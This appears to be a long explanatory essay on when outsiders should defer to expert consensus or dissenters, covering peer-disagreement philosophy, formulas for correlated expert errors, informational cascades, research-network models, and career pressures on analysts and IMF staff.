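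Averaging more people's judgments usually reduces error. If people guess the number of sweets in a jar and their errors are independent, the average of ten guesses has about a third of the typical error of one guess, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. When the others also know more than you do, Lewis would have you adopt their view entirely. Someone who can see both a sundial and an atomic clock should set their watch by the atomic clock, not to a time halfway between the two.

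His rule of thumb is to find the group best placed to answer the question and believe what it agrees on. If the group is divided, one should have little confidence in any answer. Many people instead treat a split among experts as permission to make up their own minds. Worsnip reports a good argument against this from the philosopher Michael Huemer. If specialists have studied a question for years without agreeing, it is probably very hard, and a layperson is even less likely to solve it alone.

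### "How are you better?"

Lewis puts this question to anyone who dismisses a group of experts as biased or incompetent. Economists may forecast badly, but that is a reason to prefer your own view only if you forecast better. Political bias may distort their work, but it distorts amateurs' opinions too, and amateurs know less economics. Even a fault that only professionals have may not make them less reliable than amateurs. A professor under constant pressure to publish may still understand a subject better than a well-read layperson without that pressure.

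Even if your judgment is better than the professionals', some other group's may be better still. Lewis gives the example of someone who shows that academic philosophers are hopeless about consciousness. The best available experts might then be intelligent people outside universities who have thought about it a great deal, and if they reject your theory, you still have a problem. He adds that most crackpots can explain why the establishment ignores them.

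The inadequacy argument does not answer Lewis's question, because a central bank with poor incentives may still understand money better than an amateur critic. But Lewis's point about another group supports Yudkowsky here, since many economists outside the Bank of Japan agreed with Yudkowsky.

A dissenting expert can justify disagreeing with the majority more easily than an amateur can, because the expert has the same training as the majority. But Lewis thinks that even experts should move towards their colleagues' view, and move further the more colleagues hold it. Otherwise each dissenter would have to believe, without outside evidence, that the colleagues are the ones who are wrong.

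Lewis advises a dissenter who has found something new to publish it and see whether other specialists change their minds. Until then, he says, the dissenter should believe whatever those specialists would probably conclude after hearing the evidence. He describes a bet, suggested by Pablo Stafforini, that would put this into practice. A dissenter and a sceptic hire an expert to read the dissenter's case. If the expert moves substantially towards the dissenter's view, the sceptic pays the fee. Otherwise, the dissenter pays.

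This test is sensible where experts can freely say what persuaded them. It is less useful where saying so would hurt their careers, which is the situation the argument for dissenters describes. In that situation, a retired expert or one from a neighbouring field would be a better judge.

### Should equals meet in the middle?

Philosophers have argued for decades about Adam and Beatrice's problem, which they call *peer disagreement*. An epistemic peer is, roughly, someone as likely as you are to be right about the question. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the *equal weight view* that you should think a peer who disagrees with you is just as likely to be right as you are.

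Elga's main argument uses horse races. You and a friend think you are equally good at seeing which horse wins. You watch a long series of races and compare notes without learning the results. Suppose you are entitled to be 70% confident that you are right each time you disagree. After a hundred disagreements, you should expect to have been right in about seventy of them, which would give you good grounds for thinking yourself the better judge. That conclusion is absurd, because all you have learned is that your friend disagrees with you. Elga infers that you were never entitled to the 70% confidence.

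Giving a peer's view equal weight does not always mean splitting the difference. David Christensen, who also defends moving towards one's peers, imagines two friends working out a share of the bill for a modest dinner, where one gets $28 and the other $280. Nobody thinks they should settle on $154. Elga explains that your confidence should depend on how likely you would have thought yourself to be right, before doing the sum, if you had known how the two of you would disagree. Most people would expect to be right if a friend gave an obviously crazy answer. But if your friend finds your answer just as crazy, and each of you has been right about equally often in past disputes of this kind, you should again give yourself even odds.

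In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) makes the best-known case for sometimes holding firm when a peer disagrees. He agrees that if two people have equally reliable thermometers, one reading 68 degrees and the other 72, neither should favour their own. But people who disagree about a hypothesis can also examine the evidence behind their opinions. Suppose you and I study the same evidence. You give the hypothesis a probability of 0.2, which is what the evidence supports, and I carelessly give it 0.8. On the equal weight view, we should both move to 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that you should move as far as I do when only I made a mistake. In another of his cases, two people both misread the evidence and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. On the equal weight view, it is reasonable for them to settle on 0.8, even though the evidence supports only 0.3.

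Kelly argues instead that a person should respond to the total evidence, including both the original material and the fact that a peer read it differently. A careful reader should then revise their view a little, and a careless reader a lot. This is an attractive account of what a perfect reasoner would do, but it is harder to use as advice because the careless reader feels just as careful as the careful one. Elga makes much the same point about the horse races. Even if you did judge them better than your friend, comparing your verdicts gives you no evidence of it.

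The dispute continues. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* answers Kelly by defending something close to Elga's position. *More Hope for Conciliationism* describes a remaining puzzle, which is that people seem to ignore part of their evidence whether they keep their views or change them.

For an outsider, though, the two sides give much the same advice. Kelly accepts that someone who has only peers' opinions to go on should weigh them equally, and that the opinions of many independent peers can far outweigh the original evidence. A layperson who can't assess a statistical model of the Japanese economy has little but opinions to go on. That layperson could side with a few dissenters on Kelly's grounds only by claiming to have read the evidence correctly where most specialists had not.

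### Does modesty defeat itself?

The equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, as the philosopher Brian Weatherson points out, and philosophers disagree about it. By Lewis's own account, views like his are in the minority among epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief. If Lewis should defer to experts, it seems he should defer to the epistemologists and give up his strong modesty.

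Lewis replies that opponents may mean only that people are entitled to hold firm, not that holding firm makes them more accurate. He adds that many other theories, including milder forms of modesty, also run into trouble when applied to themselves. And the objection shows at most that nobody should believe in modesty, which could still be true. In the end he recommends modesty about everything except the rules of modesty, which he admits is inelegant. Bogardus (2009) answers the objection to the equal weight view differently, by distinguishing what people know from reports from what they know by direct acquaintance.

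The exception weakens Lewis's position, because others will want exceptions of their own. But the objection has little bearing on the practical advice. Condorcet's arithmetic holds whatever most epistemologists believe, and a patient can follow most cardiologists without having a view about epistemology.

### Choosing the experts takes judgment too

Before people can defer, they have to decide whom to defer to. Yudkowsky once asked a defender of modesty why he did not believe in God when most people on Earth do. The man answered, "Just no." Yudkowsky replied that if modest people may say "just no" about God, he could say it about interpretations of quantum mechanics.

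Lewis gives a better answer than "just no". He puts the probability that God exists at about 0.1. He largely discounts the world's believers because they did not form their beliefs independently, and philosophers of religion because of who chooses that career. He lowers his estimate because other well-informed people doubt, but keeps it well above zero because some very able people believe. Each step is reasonable, though someone with a different starting view could have adjusted differently and reached 0.5. Lewis concedes that such adjustments leave room to fudge and start to look like ordinary argument about whether God exists.

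Strict modesty also has trouble with experts who talk nonsense. Elga would believe his weather forecaster if she predicted snow, but if she predicted that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. Some critics of modesty generalise from cases like this, arguing that an expert's reasoning on a question is evidence of how good she is. If a doctor you trusted defended a new heart drug by citing the position of Mars, it would be strange to keep trusting her about the drug merely because you had already classed her as an expert.

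That seems right, so strong modesty must have exceptions. But this exception is dangerous, because anyone can use it to disqualify every expert who disagrees with them. Someone who thinks vaccines are harmful, for example, may treat belief in vaccines as proof of incompetence. One safeguard is to mark down an expert only for mistakes that other experts would also recognise. Most doctors would reject the astrological argument, so a patient who rejects it is still following the majority. An outsider who uses this test could dismiss a few bad members of a consensus, but not the whole consensus.

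As a compromise for questions that cross fields, Lewis suggests using your own judgment to break the problem into parts and deferring to the relevant experts on each part. Some astronomers once thought space travel impossible. They agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration it would take but had no special knowledge of whether an engine could produce it. Someone who had asked the astronomers about the acceleration and the engineers about the engine would have done better than someone who asked either group about space travel as a whole.

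### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky mainly objects that modesty makes people ignore what they know about themselves. Someone who has studied common reasoning errors and practised avoiding them has some evidence that their judgment is better than average. Defenders of modesty reply that any crank could say the same.

He answers with an example about dreams. Dreamers often think they are awake. Suppose a third of all the moments in which people think they are awake occur in dreams. If your only evidence were that you think you are awake, you would have to put the chance that you are asleep at one in three. But a waking person has much more evidence than that, and dreamers' failure to notice that they are dreaming is no reason for people who are awake to ignore that evidence.

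The example refutes any rule that forbids people to use evidence about themselves. Lewis's rule is less strict. He allows better judges to get more weight, but requires evidence that would also convince someone like Oliver. Oliver can tell a waking person from a sleeping one, but he would find it much harder to choose between two people who disagree about Japan when both have read about cognitive bias and feel that it helped. He would want to see how their earlier predictions turned out.

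Yudkowsky also says he would take modesty very seriously if he saw modest people outperforming others. That is a fair test, but it also applies to his own method, and Lewis believes that even the better contrarians are wrong more often than right.

### Two levels of belief

If everyone deferred to the majority, nobody would look at the evidence afresh, so nobody would discover anything new or find out when experts are wrong. Worsnip adds that crowds are wise only if their members do some thinking of their own, so widespread deference would make majorities less reliable.

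Lewis's solution is to separate an impression from an all-things-considered view. A researcher can develop an unpopular theory, argue for it in public and spend a career on it while believing it is probably wrong. The work is still worth doing if one such theory in twenty turns out to be right.

He recommends that people share their impressions and mostly keep their all-things-considered views to themselves, so that others don't count the same opinion twice. Suppose Adam's impression is 0.8, and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 0.4. The average is 0.53. But if Beatrice has already moved to 0.6 out of respect for Adam, and reports only that figure, Charlie will average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and get 0.6, because Beatrice's figure already includes part of Adam's opinion.

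Sumner's 2016 post on Econlib is a clear example of holding two such beliefs at once. He describes himself as a "worker ant" whose job is to look independently of the consensus for the truth about monetary policy, and so to nudge the profession towards it. But he says that if he became a dictator, he should implement the consensus instead of his own theory, because he can see no objective reason to prefer his view to Krugman's. He compares himself to a fund manager who works hard to beat the market but tells his mother to buy an index fund, which holds the whole market.

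A reader asked Sumner whether he would really defer to the Federal Reserve's committee if he were its head, had the power to overrule all the other members, and saw them about to repeat what he regarded as the Fed's great mistake of 2008. Sumner answered that it would be irresponsible to do anything else. He would think it a bad idea to give an unnamed lone economist with a blog the right to overrule the Fed, and learning that he was the blogger should not change his mind. In a comment on Econlib (2009), he had already asked how often a central bank that followed "minor cranks like me" would happen to find a genius.

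Another reader objected that Sumner does not have two beliefs. If he would always act on the consensus, then the consensus is what he believes, and his own theory is only something he feels inclined to believe. This may be largely a matter of words, since Lewis's term "impression" describes much the same thing. More substantially, the same reader pointed out that Sumner's preference for market forecasts over expert opinion is also a theory of his own. Sumner thinks that interest rates should be set where markets expect them to produce the best results. His answer about the Fed was still consistent, because in the reader's story he had wanted to introduce a policy based on markets, and he agreed to give that up too.

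It also matters whose consensus one means. Sumner's example of someone who gains by following the consensus was the economist Bryan Caplan, who has won almost all of his public bets. But in *Why I Win*, Caplan (2016) denied that he generally bets with the consensus, whose views on interesting questions he finds "innumerate and paranoid". He added that betting markets reflect only the few people willing to risk money. Betting with them may mean betting against most of the public, and perhaps against most specialists.

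Some people may find it too hard to keep the two levels apart. Lewis grants that few people can spend years on a theory they expect to fail, and that the best researchers may need to be overconfident. If so, their readers should allow for that overconfidence.

Sumner's blog gave its readers, including Yudkowsky, his own impression. He wrote the posts on Japan to change other economists' minds, and said little in them about how far he would trust his judgment over theirs. A reader who adopted the confidence of those posts would have been more certain than Sumner thought anyone in his position should be.

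## How much is agreement worth when experts influence one another?

Under Condorcet's arithmetic, two hundred specialists far outweigh five dissenters only if the two hundred make their mistakes independently. Otherwise, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, and how much weaker depends on how they came to agree.

### Leaders and followers

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who already knows what the guru thinks learns nothing more by asking one follower or a thousand, even though the followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they share all his beliefs.

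Goldman proves the point with a little probability theory. Let *H* be some claim, *X* the fact that the leader believes it, and *Y* the fact that the follower does. An outsider who learns both facts should multiply the odds on *H* by

$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X \text{ and } H)}{P(Y \mid X \text{ and not } H)}$$

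The first fraction on the right is the evidence from the leader's opinion. If the leader is right 70% of the time, it is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The second is the evidence the follower adds. A blind follower always agrees with the leader, whether *H* is true or false, so the second fraction is 1/1 and the follower's agreement doesn't change the odds.

A follower's agreement can be worthless as evidence even if the follower sometimes disagrees with the leader. A junior economist might side with a famous professor 80% of the time, depending on mood and who else is in the room. If the chance is 80% whether the professor is right or wrong, the fraction is 0.8/0.8, which is again 1. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. A follower's agreement adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong.

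An expert can meet this condition by reaching the view separately, for example through a different experiment. An expert can also meet it by listening to the leader's reasons, thinking of objections the leader missed, and agreeing only after answering them. This second expert was heavily influenced by the leader but might still have caught a mistake.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that an outsider who knows nothing about how experts influence one another may treat them as independent, and so may count how many are on each side. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field very often learn from the same third parties, even if they never influence each other directly. He accepts that an outsider may be right to follow an overwhelming majority whose members seem to think for themselves at least partly, but not a modest majority. He would not tell outsiders to follow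 believers in creation science even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, because he assumes that the believers depend more on their opinion leaders than the biologists do.

### Followers who choose or check

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general, because people usually choose whom to follow and their choice can be informative. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, an overview of the debate by Alves and Posselt, gives the example of a weather forecaster. You hear a forecast of a cold day, then learn that several sensible people believe it because they know the forecaster's record. They are non-discriminating reflectors, since they would have repeated today's forecast whether it was right or wrong. But people who are bad at forecasting may be good judges of forecasters, and their trust is a reason for you to trust this one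 more.

Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and describes how it applies to climate science. Even if most climate scientists took their view of human-caused warming from a few colleagues, they would be well placed to know which colleagues are competent, so an outsider would still have good reason to believe the majority.

Coady is right that such agreement counts, but only up to a limit. Suppose you think a forecaster is equally likely to be good, and right 90% of the time, or bad, and right 50% of the time. You should be 70% confident in the forecast. You then learn that a neighbour follows this forecaster after checking past forecasts, a method that leads the neighbour to follow 80% of good forecasters and 20% of bad ones. The forecaster is now 80% likely to be good, and your confidence in the forecast should rise to 82%. More neighbours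 who made their own checks would raise it further, but never above 90%, because even good forecasters are wrong 10% of the time. Neighbours who chose the forecaster because everyone else had would add very little. If two good forecasters worked independently and agreed, you could be almost 99% confident.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues on broader grounds that agreement between equally rational people doesn't become worthless merely because one relied on the other. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her argument with a logic exam. Anna gives one answer to a question, and Beth and Chad give the other, but Chad copied from Beth. For Lackey, the value of Chad's agreement depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's working, his agreement is some evidence for her answer. If he only made sure that Beth was good at logic, his agreement is at least some evidence that she is. If he copied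 without thinking, his answer adds nothing, but Lackey attributes this to his reasoning less well than Beth, rather than to his reliance on her.

Even partial checking can be worth a lot. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad finds half of her mistakes and never changes a right answer. We can be 83% confident in Beth's answer alone, and Chad's agreement raises this to 91%. Agreement from an equally able student who had worked alone would have raised it from 83% to 96%.

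Barnett accepts that checking counts, but he defends the principle that completely dependent opinions add nothing. He considers one opinion completely dependent on another if someone who knew how both people form their opinions could have predicted the first from the second with certainty. So Chad's agreement counts when there was a real chance that he would disagree.

In Barnett's main example, millions of people agree without copying one another. They tell the sex of a chicken by its strut, while Dawn tells it by the bird's head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn judges a passing chicken female, and the millions judge it male. An outsider should think the two answers equally likely, because everyone who judges by strut was bound to give the same answer, so the millions provide only one method's worth of evidence, even if they have never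 met.

A field with one dominant method can be in much the same position. Economists in different countries who run the same statistical model on the same data will get the same answer, even if none of them fears a senior colleague. A dissenter with a different and equally good method would then deserve as much weight as all of them combined. In practice it is hard to know that the other method is equally good, whereas Barnett's outsider simply knows it.

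Another of his examples is a student who asks three friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. That student may well be more reliable than any of the friends, but the student's answer adds no information for someone who has already heard all three. Similarly, a good review article may be the best single source on its subject, but a reader who counts it alongside the studies it summarises counts those studies twice.

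Specialists probably seldom rely entirely on one another's judgment. Worsnip agrees with Lackey that experts do at least some checking of one another's work, so each further expert usually adds some evidence. A large consensus is therefore stronger evidence than one expert's opinion, but weaker than the same number of independent opinions.

### The effective number of opinions

A standard result in statistics gives a way to put a number on this. Suppose *n* experts each estimate some quantity, such as how far a policy would raise inflation. Each estimate is the truth plus an error. The errors average out to zero in the long run and have variance σ², which is the average squared error. Let ρ be the correlation between any two experts' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The variance of the experts' average estimate is the sum of *n* variances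 and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

With *m* independent experts, the variance of the average would be σ²/*m*. The two are equal when

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

This *m* is the effective number of independent experts.

| Experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
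| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 200 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.5, a group of any size is worth at most two independent experts, and going from twenty experts to two hundred adds almost nothing. But the effective number never falls below one, so under these assumptions correlated errors cannot make a group's average worse than a single member's estimate.

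Suppose that twenty experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 disagree with three equally accurate but fully independent ones. The twenty are worth about 1.9 independent experts. Weighting each group's estimate by the number of independent experts it is worth minimizes the expected squared error of the combined estimate, so the three get 3/(3 + 1.9), or about 61% of the weight. If the twenty say a policy would raise inflation by 2 points and the three say 4, the best combined estimate is about 3.2 points.

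If the three independents' typical error is twice as large, their average squared error is four times as large, and the three together count for only three-quarters as much as one of the others. Their share of the weight falls to about 28%, and the best estimate to about 2.6. So a moderate loss of accuracy can cancel a large advantage in independence.

The calculation has several assumptions:

- The errors within each group are of the same typical size, and every pair in the group has the same correlation.
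- Nobody's errors lean in a known direction. If an outsider knew that career pressure pushed estimates down by one point, adding a point back would be better than giving the estimates less weight.
- The two groups' errors are unrelated. If faulty official statistics mislead everyone by the same amount, the weights stay the same but the combined estimate deserves less trust.
- The question is about a quantity. A 61% weight is not a 61% chance that the dissenters are right.

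The formula also assumes that the outsider chose the two groups by something other than their opinions, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose 23 equally able experts work separately and all miss the truth by varying amounts. The three with the highest estimates will look like bold dissenters, but an outsider who singles them out has mostly selected for large errors. To apply the formula fairly, the outsider has to find everyone free of the profession's pressures, including those who agree with the majority. If ten retired central bankers have views on deflation and three of them reject the consensus, the views of all ten count as independent evidence.

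The table also shows how much it matters whether the dissenters are independent of one another. Five independent dissenters are worth slightly more than two hundred specialists whose errors have a correlation of 0.2. If the dissenters' errors have the same correlation, the five are worth only 2.8 independent dissenters, and the majority gets most of the weight.

We can measure ρ only where the truth eventually comes out, for instance by comparing economists' past forecasts with what happened. We can't infer it from how much experts agree, because good experts also agree when the answer is clear. If all the doctors in a hospital see a broken leg on an X-ray, that doesn't suggest they share their errors. In a field with thin expertise, the truth seldom comes out, so any figure for ρ is largely a guess, though the formula still shows how much depends on it.

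### When two opinions are stronger than either

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having an illness before any tests, and two doctors each conclude that the chance is 70%. If one used a blood test and the other a scan, and the two tests err independently, each result multiplies the odds by 7/3. Together they raise the odds to 49 to 9, or about 84%. If the second doctor only copied the first doctor's conclusion from the file, the probability remains 70%.

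The rule of multiplying odds is called Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", and comes from Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. If you give a claim probability *p* and someone else gives it *q*, the combined probability is

$$\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)}$$

"Synergy" here means that two people's probabilities support each other, so the combined probability is higher than either. Averaging can never produce this. If two doctors each say 70%, their average is 70% whether they ran separate tests or one copied the other.

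Upco and averaging suit different situations. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that, for opinions about objective chances such as a coin's bias, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. If you watched ten tosses of the coin and I watched ten others, together we have seen twenty. If we watched the same ten, Upco would count them twice. In Lewis's example, Adam gave a tree a 0.8 chance of being an oak and Beatrice gave it 0.4, and they had already told each other all their reasons. Upco would give them about 0.73, but neither had separate evidence left to add, so averaging was more sensible.

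Combining two people's estimates should also count their shared starting point only once. If two people with no special evidence each give a fair die a one in six chance of landing on six, their odds are both 1 to 5. Multiplying those odds gives 1 to 25, or a one in 26 chance. Dividing the result once by the starting odds brings it back to one in six. This step is needed whenever the starting odds are not even.

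The same paper argues that laypeople can sometimes use Upco to settle disputes between experts, though they would have to know roughly how much the experts' evidence overlaps. Weatherson (2021) uses three cases in *Mixing Expert Opinion* to show that the right way to combine two experts' opinions depends on what one believes about how the experts are related. The difference this makes grows quickly with the number of experts. If twenty independent experts each gave a claim a 70% probability, they would justify odds of about 23 million to one, whereas twenty who copied one colleague would justify odds of only 7 to 3.

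### How honest people can all be wrong

Two papers from 1992 explain how a large group can come to agree on the basis of very little evidence, even if everyone in it is honest and reasons well. One is *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* by the economist Abhijit Banerjee. In the other, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch named the process an *informational cascade*.

Imagine doctors deciding one after another whether to prescribe a new drug. The drug doesn't work, but the doctors start out thinking it equally likely to work or not. Each has run a small private trial with a 70% chance of giving the right result. Each can see what earlier doctors decided but not their trial results, and a doctor whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with their own trial.

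1. Anna's trial happens to favour the drug, so she prescribes it. Everyone can infer what her trial showed.
2. Ben's trial also happens to favour the drug, so he prescribes it. If his result had gone the other way, his evidence would have been balanced and he would have refused. Everyone can therefore infer his result too.
3. Chloe's trial correctly goes against the drug. But she knows of two results in favour and only one against, which makes it 70% likely that the drug works. She prescribes it.
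4. Dan sees three prescriptions, but he realises that Chloe would have prescribed the drug whatever her trial showed. Her decision tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was, so he prescribes it too, whatever his own trial shows.
5. Every later doctor reasons as Dan did. After a hundred doctors have prescribed the drug, 98 of the trials have had no effect on anyone's decision.

A cascade starts as soon as one side leads by two visible results, usually within the first four doctors. It settles on the right answer about 84% of the time, which is as much confidence as you could have in two independent experts who agree and are each right 70% of the time. If the hundred doctors had pooled their trial results instead, they would almost certainly have been right.

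The doctors in this story faced no career pressure, yet a cascade still formed, so one can also form among independent-minded dissenters. Seeing one another's evidence helps protect people from cascades. If Dan's trial had also gone against the drug, and he and Chloe had published their results, the next doctor would have known of two results on each side. This is another reason for Lewis's advice that people should share their impressions as well as their all-things-considered views. Coady also uses cascades to explain what he thinks is true in Goldman's principle.

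Scientists publish much of their evidence, so the model fits them less well than it fits people choosing a restaurant by how full it is. But few specialists examine the evidence on every question they have a view about, and an outsider who reads a survey of their opinions sees only their decisions.

Expectations can also affect what experts observe. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation called N-rays. Several other French physicists reported seeing the rays too, presumably because of Blondlot's standing, and the theory became widely accepted among physicists in France. Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, cites this as an example of a scientific bandwagon. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed, but the experimenters went on reporting the rays.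 Each French report seemed to be a separate observation, so an outsider who asked only whether the physicists had looked for themselves would have overestimated their independence.

### When too much communication hurts

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that communication can harm a research community even if everyone shares all their data honestly. In his computer model, published in 2007 and developed further in 2010, scientists choose between an established treatment with a known success rate and a new one that, unknown to them, is slightly better. Each scientist tests whichever treatment currently seems better, then revises their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to.

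Suppose a few early trials of the new treatment go badly by chance. If everyone hears about them at once, everyone may go back to the established treatment, and nobody then collects the results that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only two neighbours, the bad news spreads slowly, and some keep testing the new treatment long enough to find out that it is better. In Zollman's simulations, communities with fewer links were more likely to settle on the better treatment but took longer to do so.

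He illustrates the danger with stomach ulcers. Some researchers had suspected that bacteria caused them, but a 1954 study by Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in the stomachs of more than a thousand patients. Most researchers dropped the idea until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium was the main cause.

Zollman also found that stubbornness can have the same benefit as poor communication. If scientists start with strong opinions that only a lot of data can change, some of them will persist with the unpopular treatment even when everyone sees all the results. This supports Lewis's suggestion that good researchers may need to be overconfident. But stubborn scientists who also communicate little do badly, because they take too long to agree.

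In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor narrowed this result by showing that fewer links between scientists help only when the problem is hard, with few scientists, small samples and little difference between the treatments. Otherwise, the better-connected community is about as reliable and faster. Hard problems like these are common where expertise is thin, so the finding may matter most there. The result comes from a model, though, and is more about how to organise research than whom to believe. A scientist who keeps testing an unpopular treatment can be very useful to the community even if they are probably wrong about it.

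### Why some dissent can strengthen a consensus

The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues that a few dissenting experts should often make outsiders trust the majority more, though people who reject a consensus often point to those dissenters. In one well-known count, about 97% of the climate-science abstracts that took a position on human-caused warming endorsed it. Dellsén thinks this is plausibly better evidence for human-caused warming than 100% would have been.

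Complete agreement has two explanations. Either the experts judged the evidence separately and all came to the same view, or most of them joined the majority. Dellsén gives the example of an outsider who knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory and must decide how much weight to give the views of the other 49. The outsider thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink, in which nearly all of the 49 would follow the majority regardless of the evidence. Without groupthink, each of them has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false.

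Even if the theory is true, 49 people judging separately would all accept it only about 0.6% of the time, because someone nearly always makes a mistake. Groupthink was more likely than that to begin with, so when all hundred agree, it becomes a serious possibility and the last 49 opinions lose much of their value. If 44 of the 49 accept the theory, groupthink is a poor explanation, while separate judgment of a true theory would produce exactly that result about 18% of the time. In Dellsén's example, the evidence for the theory is strongest when 95 of the hundred accept it, and unanimous acceptance is only about as strong evidence as acceptance by 86.

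The argument does not apply where experts hardly ever make mistakes. Finding a geologist who denies that the Earth is round should not make anyone more confident that it is. Oddly, an outsider who accepts the argument also has to treat dissent as evidence against the dissenters' own view. Robert Hall's lone disagreement on the Chicago panel, for example, would be a small reason to trust the twenty economists who thought the Bank of Japan could have avoided deflation.

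Dellsén makes a companion argument in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that experts' disagreement on other questions in their field can support the consensus they share. Suppose economists all accept one theory but disagree about ten others. If they agreed easily, they would probably have agreed about some of the ten. Their disagreements are therefore some evidence that they have good grounds for the theory they share. This holds only if experts are more likely to disagree about the other questions when their consensus is justified than when it is not, which is plausible, though probability theory doesn't guarantee it.

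If Dellsén is right, experts who hide their disagreements to protect their authority are making a mistake, at least with a reasonable audience. His example is a panel of geneticists that reported to the American public in 1956 on the dangers of radiation. The panel announced agreement on the main points and kept quiet about how much its members disagreed on related ones.

Both arguments depend on dissent being a sign that people think for themselves, which it may not be. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die before each exam question. He copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, when he writes the opposite. Chad sometimes disagrees with Beth, and he is right more often than not, but his answers add no evidence to hers. A field in which most people copied the leaders and a few opposed them out of temperament would also have visible dissent. Under Dellsén's formula, an outsider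 who expects some dissent even under groupthink will learn less from seeing it.

The Bank of Japan's policy board may be a real example. Nobuyuki Nakahara dissented openly, and an outsider might have taken this as a sign that the other members had each judged the question independently. If the network around the Bank was as closed as Park and his colleagues found, that outsider would have trusted the other members too much.

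## Do careers and ties to senior colleagues suppress dissent?

The argument for trusting the few experts who dissent assumes that dependence on senior colleagues distorts specialists' judgment. Researchers have looked for this effect among stock analysts, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), biologists and central bankers.

### What a bold forecast costs a young analyst

Brokerage analysts forecast companies' profits, and the companies soon publish the true figures. Prendergast's model predicts little pressure to conform where the truth comes out so soon. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, tested for this pressure by checking which analysts lost their jobs. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, after controlling for accuracy, over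 bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus. They also stayed closer to the consensus.

So conformity seems to help analysts' careers even where employers can check their forecasts. One likely reason is that a handful of forecasts isn't enough to judge an analyst by. A manager who can't yet tell a gifted newcomer from a reckless one may take a forecast far from the consensus as a sign of recklessness. The study's main weakness is that analysts weren't randomly assigned to make bold forecasts. Those who strayed from the consensus may have had other faults that their managers noticed but the accuracy measure didn't capture.

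### The IMF before the financial crisis

One of the IMF's main jobs is to warn its member countries of economic danger, but it gave few clear warnings before the financial crisis that began in 2007. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2011) reviewed internal documents from 2004 to 2007 and interviewed staff and national officials for *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*. It found that the IMF had praised America's light regulation of finance and recommended the American and British approach to other rich countries. Iceland's banks grew from about the size of the country's economy in 2003 to almost ten times its size, yet IMF staff called Iceland's prospects "enviable" in their 2007 report.

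The office blamed groupthink, among other things, by which it meant the tendency of close-knit, similar people to reason within a shared framework without questioning its basic assumptions. It also found that staff were afraid to dissent. Several senior staff members said that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", and staff saw that nobody was penalized for a conforming assessment that proved wrong. In October 2009, one of the departments most affected by the crisis surveyed its own staff, and just under half of its economists agreed that their ideas and opinions were considered and listened to.

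Such testimony is weak evidence, because people explaining a disaster may be more comfortable saying they were afraid to speak than saying they noticed nothing. A comparison within the report is more informative. One unit of the IMF's European department covered both Ireland and the United Kingdom, which shared many weaknesses. The unit warned Ireland about its banks' exposure to an overheated property market, and raised concerns there that it did not discuss in the British case. Staff generally felt freer to be blunt with small countries than with the IMF's largest shareholders.

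This may partly have been deference to expertise rather than to power. IMF staff thought that American and British officials knew their own banks better than any visitor could, and were sometimes in awe of those officials. The IMF did not warn Ireland very strongly either. In mid-2006 it told Ireland that the outlook for its financial system was positive.

IMF staff replied that groupthink was "as much a description as an explanation". They said they had probably considered contrarian views but wrongly judged the evidence for the mainstream view to be stronger. They added that the vast majority of financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had missed the crisis too. If people with no IMF career to protect made the same mistake, fear for IMF careers can't have been its main cause, though other employers may have exerted similar pressure. The evaluation also covers only one failure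 and was made with hindsight. To learn how much harm the culture did, we would also have to look at times when it produced good advice.

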